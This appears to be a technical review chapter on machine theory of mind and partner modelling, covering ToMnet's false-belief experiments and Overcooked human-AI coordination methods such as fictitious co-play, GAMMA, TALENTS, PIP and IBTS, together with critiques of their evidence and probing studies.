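To give agents false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes moved objects that the agents could not see. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5 × 5 window could see a swap only within two squares of itself. If its favourite object was moved from further away, its next step did not change.

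The researchers built a version of the Sally-Anne test from this. An agent sees its favourite blue object, walks away to reach the subgoal, and would normally turn back left to collect it. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

$$\Delta\pi_L=\frac{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})-\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})}\times100\%$$

For the real agents, the reduction was large when the object's old position was at most two squares away and zero when that position was out of sight. ToMnet, whose input included every swap, predicted the same pattern. When the swap was out of the agent's sight, it therefore predicted that the agent would head for the object's old position, much as a four-year-old expects Maxi to look in the cupboard.

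A broader test used swaps in randomly generated mazes. ToMnet's predictions again changed more for nearby swaps than for distant ones, but the effect did not drop sharply beyond two squares, and ToMnet overestimated the effect of swaps the agent couldn't see. When the population mixed agents with windows from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, ToMnet had to infer from each agent's past behaviour how far it could see, and its predictions varied with that range.

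These experiments all test for the same behaviour. A last experiment comes closer to testing for the same information. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with small windows would be wrong more often. But it needed the agents' reports as training data, and people rarely get such a complete account of what somebody else believes. The reports also had no effect on the agents' actions, because they were a separate output from the memory that controlled those actions.

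### Does ToMnet attribute beliefs?

ToMnet could pass the false-belief test by using a rule about behaviour, such as "a change more than two squares away does not affect the next move". Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin raise a version of this objection in a short paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. They built a variant, ToMnet-N, and concluded that it succeeds mostly by recognising patterns from its training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios.

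Rabinowitz and colleagues had already run a control that addresses much of this objection. They trained ToMnet on episodes with no swaps, so it could not have memorised how agents respond to them. When they repeated the broader test, the results were qualitatively the same. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin give no figures that count against this result. They also removed the mental-state network from their variant, so its failings may not apply to the original.

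The control does not rule out a subtler rule. In ordinary episodes, agents act on objects they have been near and ignore the rest. A network that had learned this could record what each agent has been near and where things were at the time. It would then correctly predict an agent's move after a swap the agent did not see. Whether such a record counts as attributing a belief depends on what one wants from a theory of mind. Rabinowitz and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, judge a model of another agent by how useful it is for prediction and planning, and by that standard the record may be enough.

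Predicting agents' behavior as ToMnet does is not enough to match people, who can use their understanding of someone's belief in many ways. Someone who knows that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard can say where he will look, what he would tell his sister and why he will be surprised. ToMnet needed an extra output and new training data before it could answer even a direct question about an agent's beliefs. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that such an observer can answer only the type of question it was trained on, and that it has access to the entire grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues concede the second point. People often have to work out that somebody else knows something they don't, but ToMnet's tasks never required this.

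### A comparison with human raters

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared models with people, which the original ToMnet paper did not do. The animations it used were based on infant studies and showed a simple shape climbing, jumping or walking around obstacles to reach objects. After watching a shape's earlier behaviour, 300 people rated how surprising its next action was. A model scored a point whenever it rated the inconsistent action as more surprising than the consistent one. None of the animations involved false beliefs.

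An extended ToMnet scored 0.90 after training on every type of trial, against 0.91 for a single human rater. But across the types of trial, the network's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's, compared with 0.55 for a Bayesian model with built-in planning and physics. Neither correlation is very precise, because there were only 13 types and people did well on all of them.

The network scored 1.00 when the preferred object was also the easier one to reach. When both objects were equally easy to reach, and only the shape's earlier choices showed which it preferred, the network scored 0.57, barely better than guessing, while people scored 0.95. Shu and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to expect shapes to avoid difficult obstacles and was not reasoning about what the shapes wanted.

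The network's overall score fell to 0.65 on types of trial left out of training, while the Bayesian model scored 0.94. On trials where the surprising action was to walk through a wall, the network got 5% right, so it nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than the alternative. Some of these failures concern physics more than psychology, but they show how a network can match people's average accuracy without making the same predictions.

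### Putting the observer inside a player

Rabinowitz and colleagues considered it an important further step to place ToMnet inside an agent that has to act with others. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in Overcooked in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They worry that an agent trained with many partners will settle on a single strategy that suits all of them moderately well, so they train several specialists and switch between them.

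They begin with ten pairs of agents, each trained with different random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs develop different habits. They then measure how well the pairs mix:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A,B)+J(B,A)}{J(A,A)+J(B,B)}$$

Here $J(A,B)$ is the score when a player from pair $A$ cooks with one from pair $B$. If two pairs each score 200 on their own, and the two mixed pairings score 150 and 130, their similarity is 0.7. An algorithm sorts similar pairs into groups, and the researchers train one specialist to cook with each group.

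To choose a specialist during play, the agent uses several networks that predict what the partner will do next with an object, such as taking an onion from the pile. One network was trained on all the groups, and each of the others on a single group. At every step, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have so far best matched those of the general network.

Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens with ten new simulated partners. It did at least as well as a single all-purpose agent in six kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. It also had a higher average score than the other methods they tried, except for an upper bound that used each partner's original teammate.

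Unlike ToMnet's embeddings, these predictions affect what an agent does in a shared task, so the method is structured to match human theory of mind in the "same role" sense. But an "intention" here is only the partner's next use of an object, and the training data is labelled as if partners never change their minds or press the wrong button. Replacing the 44 "intentions" with the game's six basic controls lowered the average score only slightly, so most of the benefit seems to come from recognising a partner's habits. Ni and colleagues tested no human partners either.

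Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes to build the partner into a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next so that an agent can practise in imagined episodes. The design divides the model's latent state in two:

$$z_t=[z_t^{\text{env}},\,z_t^{\text{team}}]$$

The first part reconstructs what the agent observes, and the second predicts the partner's next action. An added loss penalises wrong predictions about the partner and discourages abrupt changes in the partner latent $z_t^{\text{team}}$. The agent would use this latent to choose its actions, and could practise with many imagined partners by sampling different values of it.

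The paper is a proposal and reports no results. Leroy-Stone plans to test the design in Overcooked and two other sets of multi-agent environments, measuring scores with unfamiliar partners and how quickly those scores improve. These tests could show that a separate partner latent is useful, but none would compare its contents with what a person infers. The separation also needs checking. In Overcooked the agent can see its partner, so $z_t^{\text{env}}$ has to encode some information about the partner to reconstruct the scene, and the proposed loss does not stop it from encoding the partner's habits as well.

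## Overcooked: partner latents used to play with people

Ni and colleagues tested their agent only with simulated cooks. Since 2019, other researchers have had agents play Overcooked with real people. The early agents had no explicit partner latent. Later methods learn a space of possible partners, and some also estimate the current partner's position in it.

### Training with a human proxy

Carroll and colleagues asked in 2019 whether an agent cooperates better with people if it has practised with an imitation of them. They recorded pairs of people playing online and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen. They then split each kitchen's games in half and built a human proxy from each half by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a player did next in each recorded situation. The agent trained with one proxy, and the other stood in for a person in simulated tests.

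The proxies were crude. They sometimes got stuck, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored well below ordinary players. An agent that began its training with a competent proxy tended to let the proxy do all the cooking, so in four of the five kitchens Carroll and colleagues started the agent in self-play and gradually moved it over to the proxy.

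In the main experiment, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 steps per kitchen. The agent came from self-play, training with the proxy, or population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and altered copies of the best one regularly replaced the worst. The proxy-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

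These results leave out 41 games. In many of them, people seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they moved as if traffic flowed in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The proxy-trained agent used both pots and, when carrying onions, tended to adapt its route to the person's.

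The proxy may have helped because it resembled people, or because it behaved less predictably than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet the population-trained agent had the same problems. They allowed that training in a much wider set of situations, such as many different kitchens, might recover most of the lost score. Their population had only three members, and a much larger one gave a different result.

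### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, created varied partners without recording anyone. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained (when it earns about half its final score) and fully trained.
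2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from them.

The partners develop different conventions because they start from different points, and including earlier versions varies their skill. Because the partners can no longer learn, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The table shows the average number of soups delivered in simulated games of 540 steps. For the last column, Strouse and colleagues dropped the earlier versions and instead varied the size of the partners' networks and whether they had memory.

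| Partner in the test | Fictitious co-play | No earlier versions | No earlier versions, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Variety in skill therefore mattered a great deal, more than the number of partners. The score with the human proxy rose from 8.4 for four training partners to 10.6 for 32, and then levelled off.

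In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a rotating set of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a proxy-trained agent or an agent from a population of 32 trained together (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, though the preference over the proxy-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). They preferred the proxy-trained agent to the agent from the jointly trained population (p = 0.003), although teams with these two agents did not differ significantly in soups delivered.

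People rarely moved during these games. A self-play agent hardly ever meets a partner who stands still, but fictitious co-play includes such partners in training. This fits Gessler and colleagues' later finding that unfamiliar states cause much of the drop in performance with new partners.

In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent divided its cooking between them about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. We can learn little from this similarity about how the agent represents the other cook. The agent had a recurrent memory of 256 units, which could have held a partner latent as a by-product of training, but Strouse and colleagues measured the agent's play and did not examine the contents of that memory.

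### GAMMA: generating partners from a latent space

A fixed set of 96 partners leaves gaps, and a more complicated game has more strategies to cover. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a network that can produce new partners on demand. Their method, GAMMA, relies on a variational autoencoder, which has two parts:

- The encoder reads a recording $\tau$ of one player's game and outputs a probability distribution $q_\phi(z\mid\tau)$ over short vectors $z$. The distribution is a Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ in each dimension.
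- The decoder takes a vector $z$ drawn from that distribution, together with the game so far, and outputs a probability for each action the player might take next.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid\tau)}\Big[-\sum_t\log p_\theta(a_t\mid z,\tau_{0:t-1})\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

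averaged over the recordings. The first term is small when the decoder gives a high probability to what the player really did. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It keeps the latents close together, so that a vector drawn at random from the standard Gaussian should decode into a plausible player. (Liang and colleagues' own formula has the opposite sign on one term, presumably a misprint.)

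The second term penalizes information about the player. In one dimension, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. If the encoder gave every player $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the penalty would be zero, but $z$ would contain no information about the player. If it gave some player $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the penalty would be about 2.3. With $\beta=1$, this improves the objective only if $z$ makes the player's recorded actions, taken together, at least about ten times as probable. Over 400 steps, an improvement of 0.6% per step is enough, so the benefit of encoding a slight but constant habit, such as walking clockwise, easily outweighs the penalty. Encoding a mistaken belief that affects a single action might raise the predicted probability of that action from 0.1 to 0.9, but this ninefold improvement would not outweigh the penalty.

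Once the autoencoder is trained, GAMMA draws a new $z$ for each practice game, and the decoder plays as the partner that $z$ represents. The cooperating agent learns by trial and error to score well with all of these partners. To make the partners play more like people, Liang and colleagues can encode a small number of human recordings, average the resulting latents, and draw new vectors around that average. They also train the autoencoder a little further on the recordings.

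In the GAMMA study, 80 people played one-minute games with nine types of agent in Counter Circuit and a harder variant in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder kitchen, people scored 64 with an agent trained directly with one simulated population, and 88 with an agent trained with partners that GAMMA had generated from the same population. The version of GAMMA steered towards human play did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen.

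The study also weakens the case against human data. In the harder kitchen, the older agent trained with a human proxy did better than every earlier method that used only simulated partners, including fictitious co-play. Strouse and colleagues had found the reverse in simpler kitchens, using a proxy trained on half of the five games recorded per kitchen. GAMMA also can't make up for a narrow population. One population never learned to make tomato soup, and agents trained with partners generated from it never learned to either.

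In GAMMA's main experiments, the cooperating agent never receives the latent $z$, which the generator uses only to produce training partners. GAMMA's success is therefore not evidence that an agent benefits from a latent of its current partner. One participant thought the agent had learned from them because it began putting onions on the counter after they did. The agent may have been adapting to the person, or it may have been reacting to the onions on the counter.

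### TALENTS: identifying the partner during play

TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, gives the cooperating agent an estimate of its partner. It trains an autoencoder, sorts the latents into $K$ clusters, and generates practice partners from each cluster. For each cluster, the cooperating agent learns a set of adjustments that make each of its actions more or less likely.

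With a new partner, the agent has to find the right cluster. Running the encoder on the partner's recent moves would be the obvious way, but the researchers warn that this can fail with people, whose play differs from the training data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, a shorter paper on the same method, use the decoder instead. At every step, the agent draws a vector $z_c$ from each cluster $c$ and calculates how probable the partner's latest action $a$ would be for such a player in situation $o$. It then updates a weight $w_c$ for each cluster:

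$$\tilde w_c=\frac{w_c\,p(a\mid z_c,o)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p(a\mid z_j,o)^{\eta}},\qquad w_c^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The agent follows the cluster with the largest weight. If $\eta=1$, the first formula is Bayes' rule, so TALENTS updates its estimate much as the Bayesian models of human judgement do. However, its hypotheses are clusters of past behaviour, while those in Baker and colleagues' model are combinations of belief and desire.

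The second formula, called fixed share, gives every cluster a small minimum weight in case the partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, $\eta=1$, and each action is three times as probable under the partner's current strategy as under the other. If the partner uses one strategy for 100 steps and then switches, Bayes' rule alone would need more than 100 further steps to give the new one more weight. With $\alpha=0.02$, fixed share would do so after four steps. Li and colleagues tested fixed share by replacing a simulated partner halfway through a game. A version of the agent without it kept its first estimate and scored lower in the second half.

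Fixed share is one of a family of regret-minimising algorithms. Regret here is the difference between the agent's total prediction loss and the loss from the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, with a limited number of switches. A bound on regret limits how badly the agent predicts its partner, but it does not guarantee a good score, since the agent might predict a partner well and still have no good way of working with them.

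The next table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners. Each of them, like the 24 partners used in training, had its own mix of rewards for particular kitchen events. The last column is for a single agent trained directly with the whole population.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |
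| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |

Without using any clusters, the single agent did practically as well as TALENTS in Ring. Trained with a fictitious co-play population instead, it scored only 289 in the same kitchen, against 596 for TALENTS. A training population that resembles the test partners can therefore provide part of what the latent does. Forced Coordination was the exception throughout. The researchers think TALENTS and GAMMA got too little reward to learn from when practicing with many weak partners in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

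Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds in the same kitchen, one round each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the single agent. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed. The type of agent had a significant effect on team score (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003), and teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS above the single agent for fluency (how smoothly the team worked) and trust.

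This is better evidence than GAMMA's for the value of a partner latent, because the TALENTS agent's estimate of the person affected its actions. But TALENTS differs from GAMMA in how it generates training partners and how it chooses actions during play. Li and colleagues switched off fixed share only in games with simulated partners, so the human study does not show how much of the gain came from identifying the person.

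### When the partner is out of sight

In these experiments, the encoder learned from recordings in which both cooks were always visible. PIP, the method in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, addresses the case where each player sees only the nearby squares. Suppose one recording shows a cook waiting by a pot for a partner to bring the last onion, and another shows a cook standing there idle. If the partner is out of view, the two recordings may look the same. The encoder will then give both cooks similar latents, and the decoder will generate less varied partners.

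PIP trains two autoencoders to reduce this problem. The teacher's encoder receives everything that either player can see, and the student's receives only one player's view. The researchers train the teacher first, freeze it, and then add a term to the student's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_S=\mathcal{L}_S^{\text{VAE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_T(z\mid\tau_T)\,\|\,q_S(z\mid\tau_S)\big)$$

The extra term penalises the student when its distribution for a player differs from the teacher's. If two recordings give the student identical inputs, no penalty can make it distinguish them. The teacher can help only where the student's limited view contains faint clues that the student would otherwise not use.

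The cooperating agent also has a separate recurrent memory for tracking the partner. It uses this memory to estimate the partner's current and future positions, actions over the next few steps, and longer-term tendencies. Training uses the partner's true positions and actions as labels, but during play the agent has only its own observations.

With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, PIP scored 249 in an open kitchen, compared with 163 for GAMMA and 166 for the best alternative. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 126, compared with 77 for the best alternative. In a version of Forced Coordination, its score of 25 was indistinguishable from the next best score, 24. PIP also reportedly performed strongly in a human evaluation in one of the study's three environments.

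PIP's estimates, which it calls "beliefs", are the agent's beliefs about the partner. Theory of mind also requires representing what the partner believes, which is useful here because the view is restricted. If a person leaves to fetch an onion and the agent fills the pot in the meantime, the person will probably return with an onion nobody needs. PIP might learn to predict this from similar examples, as ToMnet did with swapped objects, but none of PIP's training labels describe what the partner has seen or thinks is in the pot.

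Most of PIP's evidence comes from simulated partners, and it is unclear how well results with them predict results with people. In Carroll and colleagues' work, the proxy-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, whereas Liang and colleagues report that GAMMA's was larger. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a study designed to compare directly how agents rank with simulated partners and with people. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated training partners have human-like reaction times and limits on perception. The study with people has not yet been done.

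### Teams of three

A third cook makes the problem harder, because an agent has to coordinate with two people who are also adjusting to each other. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that training with varied partners is not enough for teams of three, which may almost never find a good division of labour by chance. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), adds three rewards to the game's own reward.

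The influence reward encourages agents to create openings for their teammates. At each step, the algorithm selects the action expected to change the kitchen most. One network estimates how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next few steps, given the current situation, and a second network estimates the same probability given both the situation and what the agent just did. The agent's reward is the increase from the first estimate to the second, averaged over its teammates, with any decrease counted as zero. If an agent's move raises the estimate for one teammate from 0.30 to 0.55 and lowers it for the other, the agent receives $(0.25+0)/2=0.125$.

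Sheng and Paleja use this reward, along with a second one for unusual actions, to train a collection of different teams. Another network then reads the recent play of any team and turns it into a vector $c_t$. From $c_t$ it calculates a probability $p_t(m)$ that the play came from each team $m$ in the collection. If $S(m)$ is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

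$$Q(h_t)=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

where $h_t$ is the recent history. The steering reward pays the agent when $Q$ rises over the next few steps. For example, suppose that the collection has two teams, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the probability of the better team goes from 0.2 to 0.6, $Q$ rises from 0.42 to 0.66 and the agent earns 0.24.

IBTS outperformed methods based mainly on partner diversity, both with simulated teammates and in a study with 30 people. Sheng and Paleja recorded 90 trajectories of play in that study, in which two people and one agent cooked together. They believe this had not been done before in Overcooked.

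The vector $c_t$ describes the whole team, so it resembles human theory of mind less than a latent for one partner does. A person in the same kitchen could judge that one teammate is slow and the other has misunderstood the order, or notice that one is waiting for the other. The vector might encode some of this, but its training only requires it to distinguish one team's style of play from another's.

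### What these latents encode

Liang and colleagues write that GAMMA's latent can be seen as encoding a person's strategy, intention, experience or style. Style is the safest of these descriptions. The autoencoder's loss rewards accurate prediction of actions and penalises latents that stray from the standard Gaussian, but it doesn't require separate axes for what the player wants and what the player believes. Suppose one cook avoids the bottom pot out of habit and another because she thinks it is broken. If they have behaved alike so far, they will have much the same latent. A person who knew their reasons would expect the second cook to start using the pot once someone told her it worked.

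Such latents plausibly contain more than style. Goals help predict actions, and ToMnet's character embedding separated agents by their favourite objects without being explicitly trained to. The partners in the TALENTS experiments were trained with different rewards, so clusters of their play may correspond to something like desires. The TALENTS paper also argues that predicting several actions ahead makes the latent capture a player's long-term intent.

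But in a familiar kitchen, a cook who wants to wash dishes looks the same as one who simply always washes them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether the latent still predicted the cook's choices after the layout or the recipe changed. They would also need to know how people regard the same partners. The questionnaires in the GAMMA and TALENTS studies asked people to rate the agents they had played with, so they don't show whether people would group simulated cooks the way the latents do.

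Timing is another difference. GAMMA's encoder produces one latent for an entire recording, much as ToMnet's character network summarises an agent's past episodes. A person's beliefs and intentions, however, can change several times in a minute. TALENTS can change its estimate at every step, but only by switching to another of its fixed clusters.

Good team scores are weak evidence of what a latent contains. Fictitious co-play improved scores with people although it had no explicit partner latent, and GAMMA improved them further without giving its latent to the cooperating agent. People also adjust to their partners. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw people learn that the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, and keep out of its way. A participant in Strouse and colleagues' study found play most efficient when a partner picked a role and stuck to it, because the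 participant could then take the other one. In such a team, the person's model of the agent may account for much of the score.

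## Overcooked: agents that represent a partner's speed without being trained to

GAMMA, TALENTS and PIP each contain a network trained to learn about partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn about its partners without such training. They trained a standard recurrent agent with a varied set of partners, rewarded it for making soup, and then searched its hidden state for information about the current partner. They found this information, but there was clearly less of it in agents that had no control over what the partner did.

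### Partners with two speeds

Their version of Overcooked divides the work into two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the cooked soup. Each partner has a pair of numbers, $[v_1,v_2]$, which set how many time steps it must wait between actions on each subtask. A partner with $[1,9]$ fills pots quickly and serves slowly. All partners run the same two fixed networks, one for each subtask, so they differ only in these waiting times.

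The waiting times came from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in tests. Both sets include 2 and 3, so four of the 25 possible test partners could also have appeared in training. The agent's own waiting time was always 2. It earned a reward for each soup delivered and, during the first third of training, a shrinking bonus for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

The agent also had an action that doesn't exist in Carroll and colleagues' original game. At any time step, it could set which subtask the partner worked on. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this full agent with three others:

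- The memoryless agent met the same partners but had no hidden state.
- The single-partner agent had a memory but trained with only one partner.
- The agent without control had a memory and varied partners but could not assign the partner's subtask. Instead, the partner changed subtask halfway through, so that the agent could see it do both.

The experiments used five kitchens, none larger than 5 × 5 squares. To guard against unlucky training runs, the researchers trained agents five times in each kitchen and kept the one with the highest score.

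### What the agents remembered

The full agent outscored both the memoryless agent and the single-partner agent. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever subtask they were faster at, which suggests that it assigned work by ability.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to predict partner speed from the agents' hidden states, recorded in games with 46 partners in all five kitchens, with 20 episodes for each pairing. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents with a memory. It was highest for the full agent and lowest for the agent without control, whose probes were less accurate even than the single-partner agent's.

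That last result is surprising because an agent that has played with dozens of partners has had far more chances to learn how partners differ than an agent that has played with one. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that a partner model emerges when the agent can influence what the partner does, and that varied partners alone are not enough.

They do not explain why the agent without control falls below the single-partner agent. It may have learned to ignore differences in speed, because they changed what it saw but not what it should do. The single-partner agent never encountered these differences in training, so it would not have learned to ignore them.

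### When it pays to know the partner

An example with invented numbers shows why training an agent to perform a task could push it to model its partner. Suppose the agent needs 30 steps to do either job for one soup. Half the partners need 20 steps to fill the pot and 60 to serve, and the other half need the reverse. If each cook sticks to one job and we ignore cooking time, the slower job determines how often the team finishes a soup. In a 400-step episode, the team makes 13.3 soups if the partner has its better job and 6.7 if it has its worse one. An agent that cannot tell the partners apart will average 10, whichever job it assigns.

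If $z$ is the type of partner, $a$ the assignment and $R$ the number of soups, the value of knowing the partner is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_a R(a,z)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_z\big[R(a,z)\big]=13.3-10=3.3$$

minus whatever it costs to find out. Now suppose the agent cannot assign jobs and simply does the one its partner is not doing. Its best action is then the same with both types of partner, so the value is zero and the reward gives its memory no reason to keep a record of speed.

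Mon-Williams and colleagues also noticed that when they made the agent faster, it tended to settle on a way of playing that ignored the partner's abilities. This fits the same explanation, because an agent that can make soup quickly by itself gains little from knowing how long a partner would take.

Research on navigation offers a parallel. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. The researchers could decode maps of the houses from these agents' memories, but found no convincing evidence of maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that maps emerge only if the task has no easier solution.

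By this reasoning, though, a partner model can be useful even without control over the partner. An agent that cannot give orders can still help a slow partner by changing its own job. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that a partner's skill could be read from the latent of an agent with no such control, although training also rewarded that agent for predicting the next state of the kitchen. It seems safer to say that partner models emerge when the agent's best action depends on the partner.

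The comparison between agents with and without control also has a flaw. When the agent had no control, its partner did only one subtask until halfway through the episode. No probe could recover the partner's serving speed before the agent had seen it serve. The agent with control could try its partner at both subtasks within the first few dozen steps. Some of the gap between the two agents may therefore reflect what they had seen rather than what they had learned to remember. Researchers could check this by replaying the recorded assignments of the agent with control to an agent without it, so that both see their partners do the same subtasks at the same times.

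Another limitation is the small number of agents. The researchers kept only the best training run, so they compared about one agent of each type per kitchen. The many episodes make the estimates for those agents precise, but they provide little evidence of how much a second successful run would have differed.

### A partner who changes halfway

In the second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner in the middle of an episode without resetting the agent's memory. During training, the partner changed in half of the episodes, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the tests, the change always came at step 300 of 600, when a partner that was fast at serving replaced one that was fast at filling pots.

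In all three kitchens tested, soup production picked up again after the change. The agent had mostly assigned its first partner to filling pots, and it moved the new one mostly to serving. Its hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner had been fast at serving from the start.

This rules out the agent forming an impression early in the game and sticking to it. But a much simpler strategy would produce the same recovery. The agent could keep the partner in its job while soup keeps coming and swap the job when production drops. Because the new partner always had the opposite strengths, swapping was always the right response. A better test would bring in a new partner that is slower than the old one at both jobs but still better at the same job. An agent that only reacts to falling production would swap the partner's job, whereas one that tracks the partner's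 speed at each job would not.

### Agents that cannot see their partner

The idea for the third experiment came from Wijmans and colleagues. The agent could observe only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding, so it could learn about its partner only indirectly, for example from whether it got soup when it went to the pot.

These partners differed in reliability rather than speed. They always worked on filling the pot, but took random actions with a fixed probability. This probability was 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 for the six test partners. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for blind agents without memory.

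These scores do not show that blind agents model their partners, although Mon-Williams and colleagues present them that way. An agent that can neither see nor remember cannot keep track of what is in the pot, so it would do badly even with a perfectly reliable partner. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more interesting, but an agent trained with erratic partners may just have learned habits that work with anyone, such as checking the pot and adding an onion when needed. Fictitious co-play also gained a great deal from unskilled training partners, and that gain can be explained without assuming that its agent modelled them.

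The researchers expected the agent to do more of the work when its partner was less capable. Counting the onions the agent carried with each partner would test this much more directly than counting soups. If the blind agents, which had no control over their partners' jobs, turn out to model their partners, they will also be a counterexample to the idea that an agent needs such control to form a partner model.

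### What the probes could have picked up

The probe trained on random numbers is a weak control. Outperforming it shows that the hidden states contain some information about speed, but almost any recurrent network's would. Wijmans and colleagues used a stricter control, running an untrained network along the same route as the trained agent and comparing the two memories. The single-partner agent is a partial substitute for that control in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study, because the probe's accuracy on it indicates how much information about speed an agent's memory picks up when the task doesn't require it. The full agent's lead over the single-partner agent is therefore better evidence than its lead over random numbers.

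The researchers trained the probe on 16 of each partner's 20 episodes and tested it on the other four, so the probe had already seen every partner it was tested on. The hidden state has 128 dimensions, and a linear rule can usually assign any labels to 46 points in a space that large. The probe might therefore have learned to recognise each of the 46 partners and assign it the right speed, without the agent having any general representation of speed. Testing the probe on partners left out of its training would show whether this happened.

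Mon-Williams and colleagues have some evidence against this possibility. They projected the hidden states onto a two-dimensional map and coloured each point by the difference between the partner's two speeds. The full agent's map was the most orderly, and the map for the agent without control was the least orderly.

However, the full agent tends to give partners the job they do faster, so its memory of those assignments will also reflect the difference between each partner's speeds at the jobs. An orderly map could mean that the agent represents how fast each partner is, or only remembers what each partner has been doing.

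None of these experiments changed the hidden state to see whether the agent's assignments would change with it. The results suggest that the agent encodes speed and assigns work by speed, but not that the encoding causes the assignments.

### Moving a memory into a new game

Mon-Williams and colleagues propose an experiment in which the agent starts an episode with its hidden state from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner. If the hidden state carries useful information about the partner, the agent should adapt sooner than one that starts with a reset hidden state.

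Wijmans and colleagues have already done this with navigation. After a blind agent had travelled from one point to another, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which made the same journey. The first agent's paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest route, and the second agent's were 85.0% as efficient, because it cut out many of the first agent's detours. The fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained network's memory, and the advantage over them was 13 percentage points.

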